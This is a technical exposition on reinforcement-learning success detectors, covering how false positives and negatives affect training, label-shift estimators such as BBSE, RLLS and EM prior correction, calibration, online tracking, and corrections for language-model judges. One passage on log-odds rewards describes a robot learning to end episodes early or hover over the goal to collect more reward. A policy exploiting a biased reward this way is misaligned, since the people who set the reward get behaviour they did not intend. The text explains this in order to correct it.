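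Lin and colleagues say this happens because a false positive encourages the robot to return to the wrong state, whereas a robot that misses one reward can still find others. That explanation fits a detector that always errs on the same states, but their experiment used random flips, which are not tied to particular states. Noise is a more likely cause, because false positives add much more of it than false negatives when few attempts reach the target.

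A detector that misses 10% of successes but accepts no failures has a J of 0.9, as does one that accepts 10% of failures but misses no successes. When 2% of episodes succeed, the first detector accepts 1.8% of episodes, all of them successes. The second accepts 11.8%, most of them failures, so measuring a change in the success rate with the same precision takes about six times as many episodes. At 98% success the comparison reverses, and the first detector requires about six times as many.

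Rad and colleagues compared the two kinds of error at equal J. With J = 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. They present this as support for their predicted convergence rates, but those rates favour the case with only false positives, where the failure rate eventually falls with the inverse square of training time rather than the inverse.

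Their formula for the advantage gap explains the result better. For the same J, the gap is larger when all errors are false negatives if the success rate is below 50%, and when all errors are false positives if it is above 50%. At the starting success rate of 12.8%, the gap with only false negatives is 2.3 times as large, assuming large groups. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight, many of which contain no accepted response and so provide no training signal. This reduces the ratio to about 1.25. The formula therefore predicts a small lead for false negatives early in training, which is what they found. None of these studies tested whether the lead reverses once the model solves most problems.

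Plesner and colleagues tested 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advising practitioners to prioritize precision, but Plesner and colleagues say the experiment can't support that advice. For each group, they decided at random whether to reject all the successes and, separately, whether to accept all the failures. If only one of these happens, every response gets the same reward and the group provides no training signal. If both happen, the failures get higher rewards than the successes. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either result, so apart from the format penalty, the experiment can't distinguish the effects of false positives from those of false negatives.

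Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied video game agents rewarded by a model that measures how well their behaviour matches a written instruction. In their comparison, simulated false positives reduced the final score more than false negatives did. Their theoretical explanation is that a false positive makes a state look closer to the goal than it is, which raises an upper bound on how far the policy can fall short of the best one. The higher bound allows worse results but doesn't guarantee them. A false negative leaves the bound unchanged.

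In El Mansouri and colleagues' maths experiments, by contrast, the one of two reward models with the higher J and lower false positive rate gave worse results without correction. It had an FPR of 0.02 and a false negative rate of 0.39, so its J was 0.59. The other had rates of 0.22 and 0.32, and a J of 0.46. Llama-3.2-1B reached only 52.5% with the first model, compared with 64.0% with the second, and Qwen3-0.6B also did slightly worse with the first. The error rates may be misleading, because El Mansouri and colleagues measured them on correct answers and on copies with altered numbers, and a policy's real mistakes can be harder or easier to spot than these altered copies.

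### Probabilities and log-odds as the reward

Some systems use the detector's probability of success directly, and that probability depends on the success rate in the training set. Adapting it to a new success rate multiplies every episode's odds of success by the same constant, so the ranking of individual episodes stays the same. A later section gives the formula.

Adapting a detector's scores to a new success rate keeps episodes in the same order, but it can change which policy has the higher average, because some scores change more than others. Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of successes and failures. Policy A always finishes with the carrot partly hidden, and the detector gives every episode 0.60. Policy B gets 0.95 on half its episodes and 0.15 on the other half, for an average of 0.55. If an engineer adapts the scores to a 10% success rate, A's average drops to 0.14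 and B's to 0.35, so B now has the higher average reward. A low assumed success rate pushes uncertain scores towards zero, which favours policies with a few very clear successes.

This reversal can happen only between policies that succeed or fail in different ways, as A and B do. If policies differ only by label shift, their successes all have the same average score, and so do their failures, so the average reward rises linearly with s. The slope of that line still depends on the assumed success rate. If the running example's detector reports the probability of success given its verdict, successes score 0.81 higher than failures on average when the assumed success rate is 50%, but only 0.25 higher when it is 2%.

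An engineer who adapts a detector's probabilities to a new success rate must also move any cut-off applied to them. If PAKT's classifiers had been trained on balanced data and their scores were then adapted to a 2% success rate, the cut-off of 0.85 would accept only episodes that originally scored above 0.996, so both TPR and FPR would fall.

Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), respond to the success rate in a simpler way. By Bayes' rule, they are a sum of two terms:

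log-odds = log(P(x | success) / P(x | failure)) + log(s / (1 − s))

The first term measures the evidence in the episode, and label shift doesn't change it. The second is the same for every episode. If each episode gets one reward at the end, changing s therefore adds the same amount to every reward, and a baseline removes it. The same is true if the detector scores every timestep and all episodes have the same length.

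If episodes vary in length, the constant adds up to a larger total in longer episodes. Moving from balanced data to a 2% success rate adds log(1/49), or about −3.9, to the reward at every timestep. Suppose a robot takes 40 steps to complete a task and collects 60 points of evidence. In another episode, it knocks the carrot off the table after 10 steps, which ends the episode with −20 points. With the extra constant, the success earns −96 and the failure earns −59, so the robot would learn to end episodes quickly. An assumed success rate above one half has the opposite effect, and a robot could earn more by hovering over the plate than by finishing. Adding the same constant for the unused timesteps removes the bias, as does giving a single reward per episode.

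Yes/no rewards have the same weakness when the detector judges every timestep. Each extra step of failure earns an average reward equal to the FPR, so longer episodes collect more reward from false positives, and a single baseline for the whole batch no longer removes this extra reward. The logarithm of the probability, which Singh and colleagues use, is an intermediate case. A change in the success rate shifts this reward by a nearly constant amount when the probability is small and by almost nothing when it is close to 1.

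### Uses that rest on precision

The simplest way to learn from a detector is to keep the episodes it accepts and train the policy to imitate them. Nothing cancels the detector's mistakes here, because the rejected episodes aren't used in training. By Russo's result for text generation, the policy's new success rate equals the detector's precision. The detector in the running example would raise a 2% success rate to 28%, and the weaker detector would raise it to 6%. Starting from 50%, they would raise it to 95% and 77%, respectively.

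If the errors were random, the engineer could repeat the process, and the odds of success would multiply by TPR/FPR each time. The running example would reach 88% success on the second round. But many detectors always give the same verdict on the same episode. Such a detector would accept everything the imitating policy produces, including the 72% that are failures, so the second round would not raise the success rate.

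If an episode ends when the detector reports success, a false positive also removes the policy's chance to finish the task. Suppose a policy that succeeds 20% of the time takes 100 frames to finish the task, and the detector checks every frame with an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 0.95. If the errors are independent, about 9% of episodes stop too early, and the true success rate falls to 18%. Of the stops, 64% are real successes, compared with 15% for a policy that succeeds 2% of the time.

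A system that retries after a rejection depends on the fraction of rejected episodes that are real failures, which falls as the policy improves. At 95% success, the detector in the running example rejects as many successes as failures, so half of all retries repeat a task the robot has already completed.

Reporting progress requires the value of s. Under label shift, the apparent success rate always moves in the same direction as s, but only J times as far. PutCarrot's 25-point improvement would look like 22.5 points with the running example and 13.5 with the weaker detector. Relative improvement is distorted more at low success rates, where the FPR makes up most of the apparent rate. If a policy improves from 2% to 12%, its success rate becomes six times as high, but the running example's apparent rate would rise from 6.8% to 15.8%, a little more than double. The weaker detector's would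 rise from 24.1% to 29.5%.

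## Estimating the success rate from the detector's verdicts

An engineer who knows a detector's error rates can work backwards from the share of episodes it accepts to the share that really succeeded. Solving the earlier equation for the apparent success rate, q = FPR + J × s, gives

s = (q − FPR) / J

The engineer measures TPR and FPR on labelled source episodes that the detector did not train on, then measures q, the fraction of target episodes the detector accepts, which needs no labels. Under label shift, both rates stay the same, so the success rate s is the only unknown. If the detector in the running example (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05) accepts 46 of 200 new episodes, q is 0.23 and s is (0.23 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.20. About 38 of the 46 accepted episodes were successes and 8 were failures.

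This is Lipton and colleagues' black-box shift estimation (BBSE) for two outcomes. It needs only the detector's verdicts and known error rates, so the detector can be biased or poorly calibrated. Epidemiologists had the formula much earlier, for estimating how common a disease is from imperfect screening tests. Buck and colleagues published an early form of it in 1966. Many statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and write it with sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR).

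The corrected reward of El Mansouri and colleagues is the same formula applied to a single episode. In the running example, an accepted episode counts as 1.06 successes and a rejected one as −0.06.

### The matrix form and its assumptions

The general form handles any number of outcomes. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source episodes that get verdict i and have true outcome j. Let μ be the list of verdict shares in the target, and let w be the list of weights, where each weight is an outcome's share in the target divided by its share in the source. Then

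μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ

Suppose the labelled source episodes are half successes and half failures. For the running example, C is

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Rejected | 0.025 | 0.475 |

With μ = (0.23, 0.77), the solution is w = (0.4, 1.6). Multiplying these weights by the source shares of one half gives 20% successes and 80% failures, as before. The weights are also useful for retraining, because counting each labelled success 0.4 times and each labelled failure 1.6 times makes the source set resemble the target.

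A third outcome, such as a near miss, would let the engineer track changes in the mix of failures. This requires at least three verdicts, which the engineer could get, for example, by splitting the detector's score into three bands.

Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions. First, the change from source to target is label shift. Second, every outcome that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. If no earlier policy solved a task, for example, the engineer has no successes on which to measure TPR. Third, C is invertible, which for two outcomes means that J isn't zero and both outcomes occur in the source.

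Under these assumptions, the estimated weights and success rate converge to the true ones as the numbers of labelled and unlabelled episodes grow. A matrix estimated from few labels could be non-invertible by chance, but the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of labels.

Lipton and colleagues also bound the error. With n labelled source episodes, m unlabelled target episodes and k outcomes, they show that with high probability

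‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (constant / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

ŵ is the estimate of w, and σ is the smallest singular value of C. The first term in the brackets comes from estimating C and grows with the size of the shift. The second comes from counting verdicts in the target.

A matrix scales a vector by a factor that depends on the vector's direction, and σ is the smallest such factor. Inverting the matrix multiplies noise in the corresponding direction by 1/σ. In the table above, the two factors are 0.5 and 0.45. The smaller, J/2, applies when episodes move from one verdict to the other, which is the change that carries information about s. If J is zero, σ is also zero, and the success rate can't be estimated from the verdicts.

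σ is also small when one outcome is rare in the source episodes. If only 2% of them were successes, σ would be about 0.019 with the same detector. This mainly affects the weights, because the weight for successes is divided by the small source success rate. The estimate of s is less accurate only because there are few labelled successes for measuring TPR. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers of each class if the builder can choose, because the detector can then be corrected for any target mix.

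The bound is conservative. It applies only when n exceeds 80 log(n)/σ², or about 3,200 labelled episodes for the running example and 10,100 for the weaker detector (TPR 0.77, FPR 0.23) on balanced data. The formula is usable with far fewer episodes, and calculating the sampling error directly is more informative for a particular case.

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), resampling the images so that class shares differed between source and target. On MNIST, they compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which compares the images themselves instead of a classifier's verdicts. BBSE's error fell faster as the data grew, and kernel mean matching was too slow to run on more than about 8,000 examples. Retraining with BBSE's weights also improved accuracy on the shifted data. Because the resampling made label shift hold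 exactly, these results show that the method works when its assumption is true, but not how often real changes are label shift.

No published study appears to have run BBSE on a success detector during reinforcement learning. The case for using it there comes from the mathematics and from results in other fields, and how well it works depends on how closely the policy's change resembles label shift. Small departures from label shift may cause little error. In the earlier example, where training raised success on the eggplant task to 90% but left the block-stacking task unchanged, BBSE with the old pooled error rates would estimate an overall success rate of 55.3%, compared with a true rate of 54.1%. If the FPR rises, BBSE counts the extra false positives as successes, a bias covered in a later section.

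### How precise the estimate is

The estimate has three sources of sampling error: the count of accepted target episodes, and the measurements of FPR and TPR. For m target episodes, n₀ labelled failures and n₁ labelled successes, its variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/m + (1 − s)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + s² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / J²

With 46 acceptances in 200 episodes and exactly known error rates, the standard error is √(0.23 × 0.77/200)/0.90, or about 0.033. A 95% interval around the estimate of 0.20 runs from about 0.135 to 0.265. Expert labels for all 200 episodes would give a standard error of 0.028, so the detector's mistakes add little uncertainty here.

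At a true success rate of 0.02, the standard error is about 0.02, as large as the rate. An FPR measured on 100 labelled failures adds an error of about 0.024. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points for 200 target episodes, first with known error rates, then with error rates measured on 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes.

| Success rate s | Running example, rates known | Running example, rates measured | Weaker detector, rates known | Weaker detector, rates measured |
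|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 0.50 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

More target episodes reduce only the sampling error in the detector's positive rate. Even with 100,000 simulated episodes, the estimate at 2% success will still be off by about 2.4 points if the FPR comes from 100 labelled failures. Reducing the positive-rate and FPR errors to half a point each would take about 3,100 target episodes and 2,250 labelled failures. At low success rates, labelled failures matter far more than labelled successes because the TPR error is multiplied by the success rate s.

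BBSE estimates the change in success rate between two checkpoints more reliably than the success rate itself. The estimated change is the change in q divided by J, so an error in the FPR mostly cancels. Suppose the engineer measures an FPR of 0.07 when the true value is 0.05, and the policy improves from 2% to 12%. From the apparent rates calculated earlier, 6.8% and 15.8%, BBSE estimates success rates of −0.2% and 10.0%. Both are about 2 points too low, but the estimated gain of 10.2 points is close to the true gain of 10.

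The choice of cut-off also affects the estimate's precision. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ, which for balanced data usually means a high J, but this isn't always best for estimating a low success rate. If a stricter cut-off gave the running example's detector a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.005, J would fall to 0.695. At 2% success, the standard error from 200 episodes would fall from 2.0 to 1.4 points because false positives would contribute less noise, but at 50% success it would rise from 3.9 to 4.9 points.

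### Negative estimates

BBSE gives a negative success rate if the detector accepts a smaller share of target episodes than its measured FPR. In the running example with a true success rate of 2%, this happens in about 12% of batches of 200 episodes, even if the engineer knows the FPR exactly. If the FPR comes from 100 labelled failures, it happens in nearly a quarter of batches.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, then corrected the resulting rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula. On the Amazon catalogues, the corrected rates ranged from 44.4% to 65.4%, and the correction did not change the order of the catalogues. On MovieLens, a film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study had only three labelled items from outside that catalogue, so the measured FPR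 could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Replacing negative estimates with zero biases the average upwards. In the running example, with 200 episodes per batch, a policy that never succeeds would get an average estimate of about 0.7%. It is better to keep negative estimates when averaging over batches and replace only a negative final average with zero. When retraining a classifier, Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero immediately, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for getting those examples wrong.

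When the estimated success rate is negative, an interval is more informative than reporting zero. Suppose the detector accepts 8 of 200 episodes and BBSE gives −1.1%. If every success rate is assumed equally likely beforehand and the error rates are known exactly, Bayes' rule puts 95% of the probability between 0 and about 3.4%. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) extends this idea by treating the confusion matrix as uncertain along with the target shares. Its method also shares information between similar classes, which helps when there are many classes but offers little for a yes/no detector.

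### Regularisation

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, stabilise the weights by pulling them towards the case of no shift. Their method, RLLS, writes the weights as w = 1 + θ, so θ is zero when source and target have the same mix. It then chooses the θ that minimises

‖C θ − b‖ + Δ × ‖θ‖

where b is the difference between the target's verdict shares and the source's. The first term asks θ to explain the change in verdicts, and the second penalises large shifts. The penalty strength Δ reflects the uncertainty in C. A final step multiplies θ by a number λ between 0 and 1, and a small λ suits cases with few target examples.

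Unlike BBSE's error bound, the bound for RLLS doesn't require a minimum number of labels, and it is smaller by a factor of about k. For a yes/no detector k is only 2, so most of the benefit is with small samples. In an MNIST experiment with 1,000 source images, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues got the best accuracy without weights when they had very few target images, with an intermediate λ when they had 10 to 500, and with full weights when they had more than 1,000. They also found cases where the unweighted classifier beat both RLLS and BBSE.

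They offer a rule for when to trust the weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, λ should be 1 if the number of target examples is at least

1 / (‖θ‖² × (σ − 1/√n)²)

and 0 otherwise, where ‖θ‖ is the largest shift the user wants to guard against. For the running example with 400 balanced source labels, a drop in the success rate from 50% to 20% justifies correction after about 9 target episodes. A drop from 50% to 45% takes about 310. With the weaker detector, the figures are 29 and about 1,030.

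RLLS suits classifier retraining better than progress reports, because it pulls the estimate towards the success rate in the detector's training set, which is often one half. If the policy succeeds 2% of the time and λ is 0.5, the RLLS estimate would be 26%. For progress reports, an engineer could pull the estimate towards the previous checkpoint's success rate, a more plausible default. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for shifts that are close to label shift, uses RLLS as its standard way to estimate class shares.

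Verdicts leave out the detector's confidence, but BBSE and RLLS also work with its scores. For two outcomes, the average score on target episodes replaces q, and the average scores of labelled successes and labelled failures replace TPR and FPR, respectively. This helps when the detector's scores never cross the cut-off but are still higher for successes. Maximum-likelihood estimation, which the next section covers, makes fuller use of the scores.

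### The same correction for language-model judges

Since late 2025, several papers have applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it instead of the usual practice of reporting the raw share of answers the judge calls correct. The paper also gives confidence intervals that account for sampling error in both the test answers and the labelled answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample distribution, assuming J is non-zero.

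*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* shows a full calculation.

A 2026 study of scientific peer review used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments from two reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs and 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J was 0.84. The researchers corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs and set any negative estimate to zero. They computed intervals by resampling the 82 papers and both error rates 10,000 times. The FPR is based on only three false positives, which alone adds an uncertainty of about 2 points to any small corrected rate. The researchers note that the correction assumes the same error rates across all the pairs.

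The formula fails if the judge's verdicts contain too little information. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for defects in the work of customer-transaction agents and found only about a fifth of them. In one case it flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct. In an illustration where the judge flags one case in ten, the corrected defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. The researchers call this an order-of-magnitude figure, partly because they measured recall for patterns of defects but needed it for single turns. The same mismatch occurs when an engineer measures a success detector's FPR on frames and applies it to whole episodes.

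*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines whether labels from one model's answers can correct the judge's verdicts on another's. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows this if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. The question matters more for a policy in training because each checkpoint is in effect a new model, so reusing old labels assumes that the detector's error rates haven't changed. A rival method, PPI++, adjusts the average of the expert labels using the judge's verdicts, so its labels must come from the model under evaluation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another alternative, a constrained maximum-likelihood method.

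### Tracking the success rate during training

A policy's success rate changes continually, so each estimate must come from recent episodes. Lipton and colleagues point out that averaging over more episodes reduces the noise, but the average then describes an older policy.

Suppose the success rate rises steadily from 20% to 50% over 3,000 episodes, or 0.01 percentage points per episode. A window of m episodes lags by about m/2 episodes. The table gives the resulting errors in percentage points for the running example when the true rate is about 30%, assuming the detector's error rates are known.

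| Window | Lag | Noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes | 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 380 episodes | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 episodes | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 |

About 380 is the best length. In general, the best window is

m = (2v / g²)^(1/3)

where g is the rise in s per episode and v = q(1 − q)/J² is the noise variance of a single episode's estimate. If the policy improved eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long. The weaker detector needs a window of about 550 episodes, and its combined error is 4.7 points.

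The engineer doesn't know g in advance, and it changes during training. Research on online label shift studies this problem, in which class shares drift as unlabelled data arrives. In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) apply the BBSE formula to each new example and use the results to update the classifier's weights. One of their methods averages all past estimates, and another takes a small gradient step on the weights after each example. They prove that the average error of both methods approaches that of the best fixed weights chosen with hindsight, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T examples. The proof for the gradient method assumes that the error is convex in the weights, which they checked only by experiment.

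The best fixed set of weights is a low standard for a policy whose success rate goes from 2% to 50%, because weights that are updated along the way can have lower error. Wu and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 by gradually moving the class mix from mostly dogs to mostly cats over 100,000 images. The original classifier had an error of 11.63%, and the best fixed weights had 10.24%. Averaging the whole history gave 10.36%, windows of 1,000 and 10,000 images both gave about 9.5%, and the gradient method gave about 9.8%.

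Fixed windows did worse on other patterns. When the mix alternated every 100 images, a window of 100 gave an error of 12.15%, compared with 11.63% for the uncorrected classifier. On 58,437 computer-science preprints in 23 subject categories, sorted by date, the error was 30.14% with a window of 100, 27.21% without correction, and 25.52% with the better version of the gradient method. With 23 categories, 100 examples are too few to estimate each share. A yes/no detector has only one share to estimate, so shorter windows would probably be enough.

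*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter standard, dynamic regret, which compares the classifier at every round with the best one for that round. Its method, ATLAS, runs several copies of the classifier that learn at different speeds and gives more weight to those with lower estimated error. ATLAS doesn't require V, the total change in class shares over T rounds, as an input, and its total extra error grows at most in proportion to V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

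In their tests on synthetic data, with 100 unlabelled examples per round, ATLAS did best when the mix changed quickly. For random jumps between two mixes, its error was 4.04%, compared with 6.60% for averaging the whole history and 7.79% for no correction. On a slow, steady change, which is closer to an improving policy, averaging the whole history did best, with an error of 4.70% compared with 5.44% for ATLAS. This conflicts with Wu and colleagues' result, where the history average did worse than the windows. Both studies measured classification error, which can stay low even when the estimated shares are somewhat wrong, so neither shows which method would estimate a policy's success rate most accurately.

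Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, first estimate the current class shares and then reweight the original classifier to match, without retraining it. The estimation algorithms average over long stretches when the shares are stable and over short ones when they change, so nobody has to choose a window. They prove the same V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) growth without assuming convexity, and that no method can do better except for logarithmic factors. In their experiments, accuracy was often 1 to 3% higher than with earlier methods.

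The window calculation gives the same rate. With the best window, each estimate's error is proportional to the cube root of v × g. If the total change V is spread evenly over T episodes, g is V/T, and adding up T such errors gives a total proportional to V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). A weak detector increases v, which is why Baby and colleagues' bound also contains a factor of 1/σ^(2/3).

These guarantees treat the detector's error rates as known. Baby and colleagues say this is reasonable if the number of rounds is at most on the order of the square root of the number of labelled source examples. With 400 labelled episodes, that is about 20 rounds. Over longer runs, error in the measured FPR and TPR becomes the main problem, and changing the window does not remove it.

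### Detecting a change

An engineer may want only an alarm when the success rate changes, such as when a robot's performance drops after deployment. Lipton and colleagues show that, under BBSE's assumptions, the source and target have the same class shares if and only if the detector's verdicts have the same distribution in both, so it is enough to compare verdicts. On MNIST, they removed a fraction of the fives from the source data and compared a classifier's outputs on source and target with a standard two-sample test. When they removed none, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. When they removed half, it detected the shift more often than a test that compared the images directly, and nearly as often as a test that used the true labels.

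For a yes/no detector, this means comparing two acceptance rates. With 200 episodes in each group, an increase in the true success rate from 20% to 30% raises the running example's acceptance rate from 23% to 32%, a difference that is just significant at the 5% level.

A significant difference in verdicts could come from a change in the detector's error rates. BBSE can attribute any apparent success rate between the FPR and the TPR to label shift, so a yes/no detector's verdicts rarely contradict the assumption. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source examples with the estimated weights and testing whether their features then match the target's. If a clear difference remains, the change wasn't label shift alone.

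Repeating a batch test after every episode would produce many false alarms. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) instead updates a running score with each new case. Its motivating example is a dengue outbreak. The method multiplies the score by each case's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that case after the change divided by its probability before. In the CUSUM version, a score below 1 is reset to 1 before the next multiplication, and a score above a threshold triggers an alarm. Under label shift, the ratio is easy to compute from the classifier's probability and the class shares before and after the change. If the new share is unknown, the method averages over possible values using a limited window of recent cases.

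Evans and G'Sell prove that the procedure is asymptotically optimal if the classifier is good enough, and in their simulations it tolerates mild violations of label shift. A poor detector delays the alarm. Suppose an engineer wants to detect when a policy's success rate falls from 20% to 10%, and sets the threshold at 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 episodes between false alarms. The alarm would come after roughly 190 episodes with true outcomes, about 270 with the running example's verdicts, and about 1,030 with the weaker detector's.

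## Correcting the detector's probabilities for a new success rate

BBSE estimates how many episodes in a set succeeded, but filtering needs the chance of success for each episode. A detector's score gives that chance only at the success rate the detector learned in training. Under label shift, one multiplication converts the score to any other success rate without retraining the detector.

### The correction formula

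Let p be the detector's probability of success for an episode with record x, and let s_train be the success rate that its scores fit. Without logarithms, the earlier log-odds formula is

p / (1 − p) = [P(x | success) / P(x | failure)] × [s_train / (1 − s_train)]

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, stays the same under label shift. Dividing out the old odds of success and multiplying by the new ones gives the prior correction:

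new odds = [p / (1 − p)] × [s_new / (1 − s_new)] ÷ [s_train / (1 − s_train)]

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula for two classes. The proof needs only the ratio of P(x | success) to P(x | failure), which the score determines even though it doesn't determine either probability separately. For any number of outcomes, the rule multiplies each outcome's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

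If a detector trained on equal numbers of successes and failures gives an episode a score of 0.70, the odds of success are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. At a 10% success rate, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the corrected odds are 2.33/9, or 0.26, and the probability is 0.21. At a 90% success rate, the prior odds are 9 to 1, so the corrected odds are 2.33 × 9, or 21, and the probability is 0.95.

The cut-off for the raw score falls as the policy's success rate rises. For this detector, an episode has an even chance of success when its raw score is 1 − s_new, so the cut-off is 0.90 at a 10% success rate and 0.10 at 90%. If the cut-off stays at 0.50, the detector accepts too many failures from a weak policy and rejects too many successes from a strong one.

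A cut-off of 0.5 is best only if accepting a failure does as much harm as rejecting a success. Elkan shows that, when correct decisions do no harm, the best cut-off is the harm from accepting a failure divided by the sum of the harms from the two mistakes. If a failure in the training data does four times as much harm as a lost success, the engineer should accept episodes with a corrected probability above 0.80. That cut-off corresponds to a raw score of 0.97 at a 10% success rate and 0.31 at 90%.

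The value of s_train matters as much as s_new, and it isn't always the share of successes in the training files. Suppose 20% of the training episodes are successes, but the builder gives successes and failures equal total weight, so the scores fit a success rate of 50%. At a new success rate of 10%, the formula corrects a score of 0.70 to 0.21 with the right s_train of 50%, but to 0.51 with 20%.

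### When the new success rate is unknown

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the new success rate and correct the scores together. They use expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data is missing. Here the missing data are the true outcomes of the target episodes. The procedure is:

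1. Start with the estimate s = s_train.
2. Correct every target episode's original score from s_train to the current s.
3. Average the corrected scores and make that average the new s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until s stops changing.

Suppose the detector gives five new episodes the scores below, and s_train is 0.50. In the first round, s equals s_train, so the scores don't change. Their average, 0.40, becomes the new s. The second round multiplies each episode's original odds by 0.40/0.60, which lowers the average to 0.34. After about nine rounds, s settles at 0.26.

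| Original score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Each round raises the likelihood, the probability of the observed records given s. Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) later proved that the logarithm of the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also the global one. For a success detector, the engineer can also compute the likelihood at values of s from 0 to 1 and choose the s with the highest likelihood.

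Five episodes are far too few for a reliable estimate of s. Saerens and colleagues recommend testing whether the success rate has changed before correcting the probabilities. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the likelihood at the estimated s divided by the likelihood at s_train. With two outcomes, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The five episodes give 0.49, which is consistent with no change in the success rate. Forty episodes with the same mix of scores would give 3.9, just above the threshold.

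In their main experiment, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different class shares. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7%, and the confusion-matrix method, which is the same calculation as BBSE, estimated 18.1%. When it was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. At the 10% share, correcting the scores with EM's estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true share. When the share hadn't changed, correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%, and the test for a change in share detected none in any of the ten runs.

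The comparison understates how well the confusion-matrix method works, because Saerens and colleagues measured the matrix on the network's own training cases. A network makes fewer errors on those than on new cases, so the method corrects too little. If the network made no errors in training and 10% errors on new cases of each class, the method would estimate a share of 18% when the true share is 10%, which is almost exactly what they found. An engineer can avoid this problem by measuring TPR and FPR on held-out episodes.

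### Why the scores must be calibrated

A detector is calibrated if, among source episodes that score 0.70, 70% succeeded, and likewise for every other score. Unlike BBSE, EM does not measure the detector's errors separately, so it infers the strength of the evidence from the scores themselves.

Suppose the detector in the running example (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05) was trained on balanced data and gives only two scores, one for accepted episodes and one for rejected episodes. If the scores are calibrated, they are 0.95 and 0.05, and EM gives the same estimate as BBSE, except that it replaces negative estimates with zero. If the detector is overconfident and reports 0.99 and 0.01, EM behaves as if the FPR were 0.01. At a true success rate of 2%, it would count most of the false positives as real successes and estimate 5.9%. If the detector is underconfident and reports 0.85 and 0.15, EM would estimate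 zero at the same true success rate.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) works through a similar two-score example and shows that the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the distance between the new class share and one half. A miscalibrated detector can therefore give good estimates on balanced test data but poor ones early in training, when successes are rare.

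Neural networks are often overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant chosen on held-out labelled data. That can make all the scores less extreme, but it can't correct a detector that leans towards one answer. Alexandari and colleagues add a constant for each class, a method that they call bias-corrected temperature scaling. For a yes/no detector, it reduces to an older method, Platt scaling:

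calibrated log-odds = a × (raw log-odds) + b

The engineer fits a and b to held-out labelled episodes. Navasardyan and colleagues found a bias towards predicting success in ambiguous footage, so b is likely to matter for success detectors.

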